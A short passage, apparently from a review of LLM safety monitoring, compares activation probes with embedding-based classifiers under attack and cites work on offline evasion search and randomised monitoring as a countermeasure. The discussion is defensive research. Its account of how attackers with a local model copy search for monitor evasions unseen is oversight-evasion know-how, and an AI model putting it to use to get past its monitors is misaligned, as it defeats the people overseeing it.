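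The two designs also differ in what attackers can access. Attackers can download many of the encoders behind embedding-based classifiers, but they can't access the activations of a closed commercial model. If they obtained the model and its probe, the advantage could reverse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes may do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that an attacker with a local copy can search for evasions offline, without the provider observing the failed attempts. They propose randomising the monitoring, so that a prompt that evades the attacker's copy may still be caught by the provider's.
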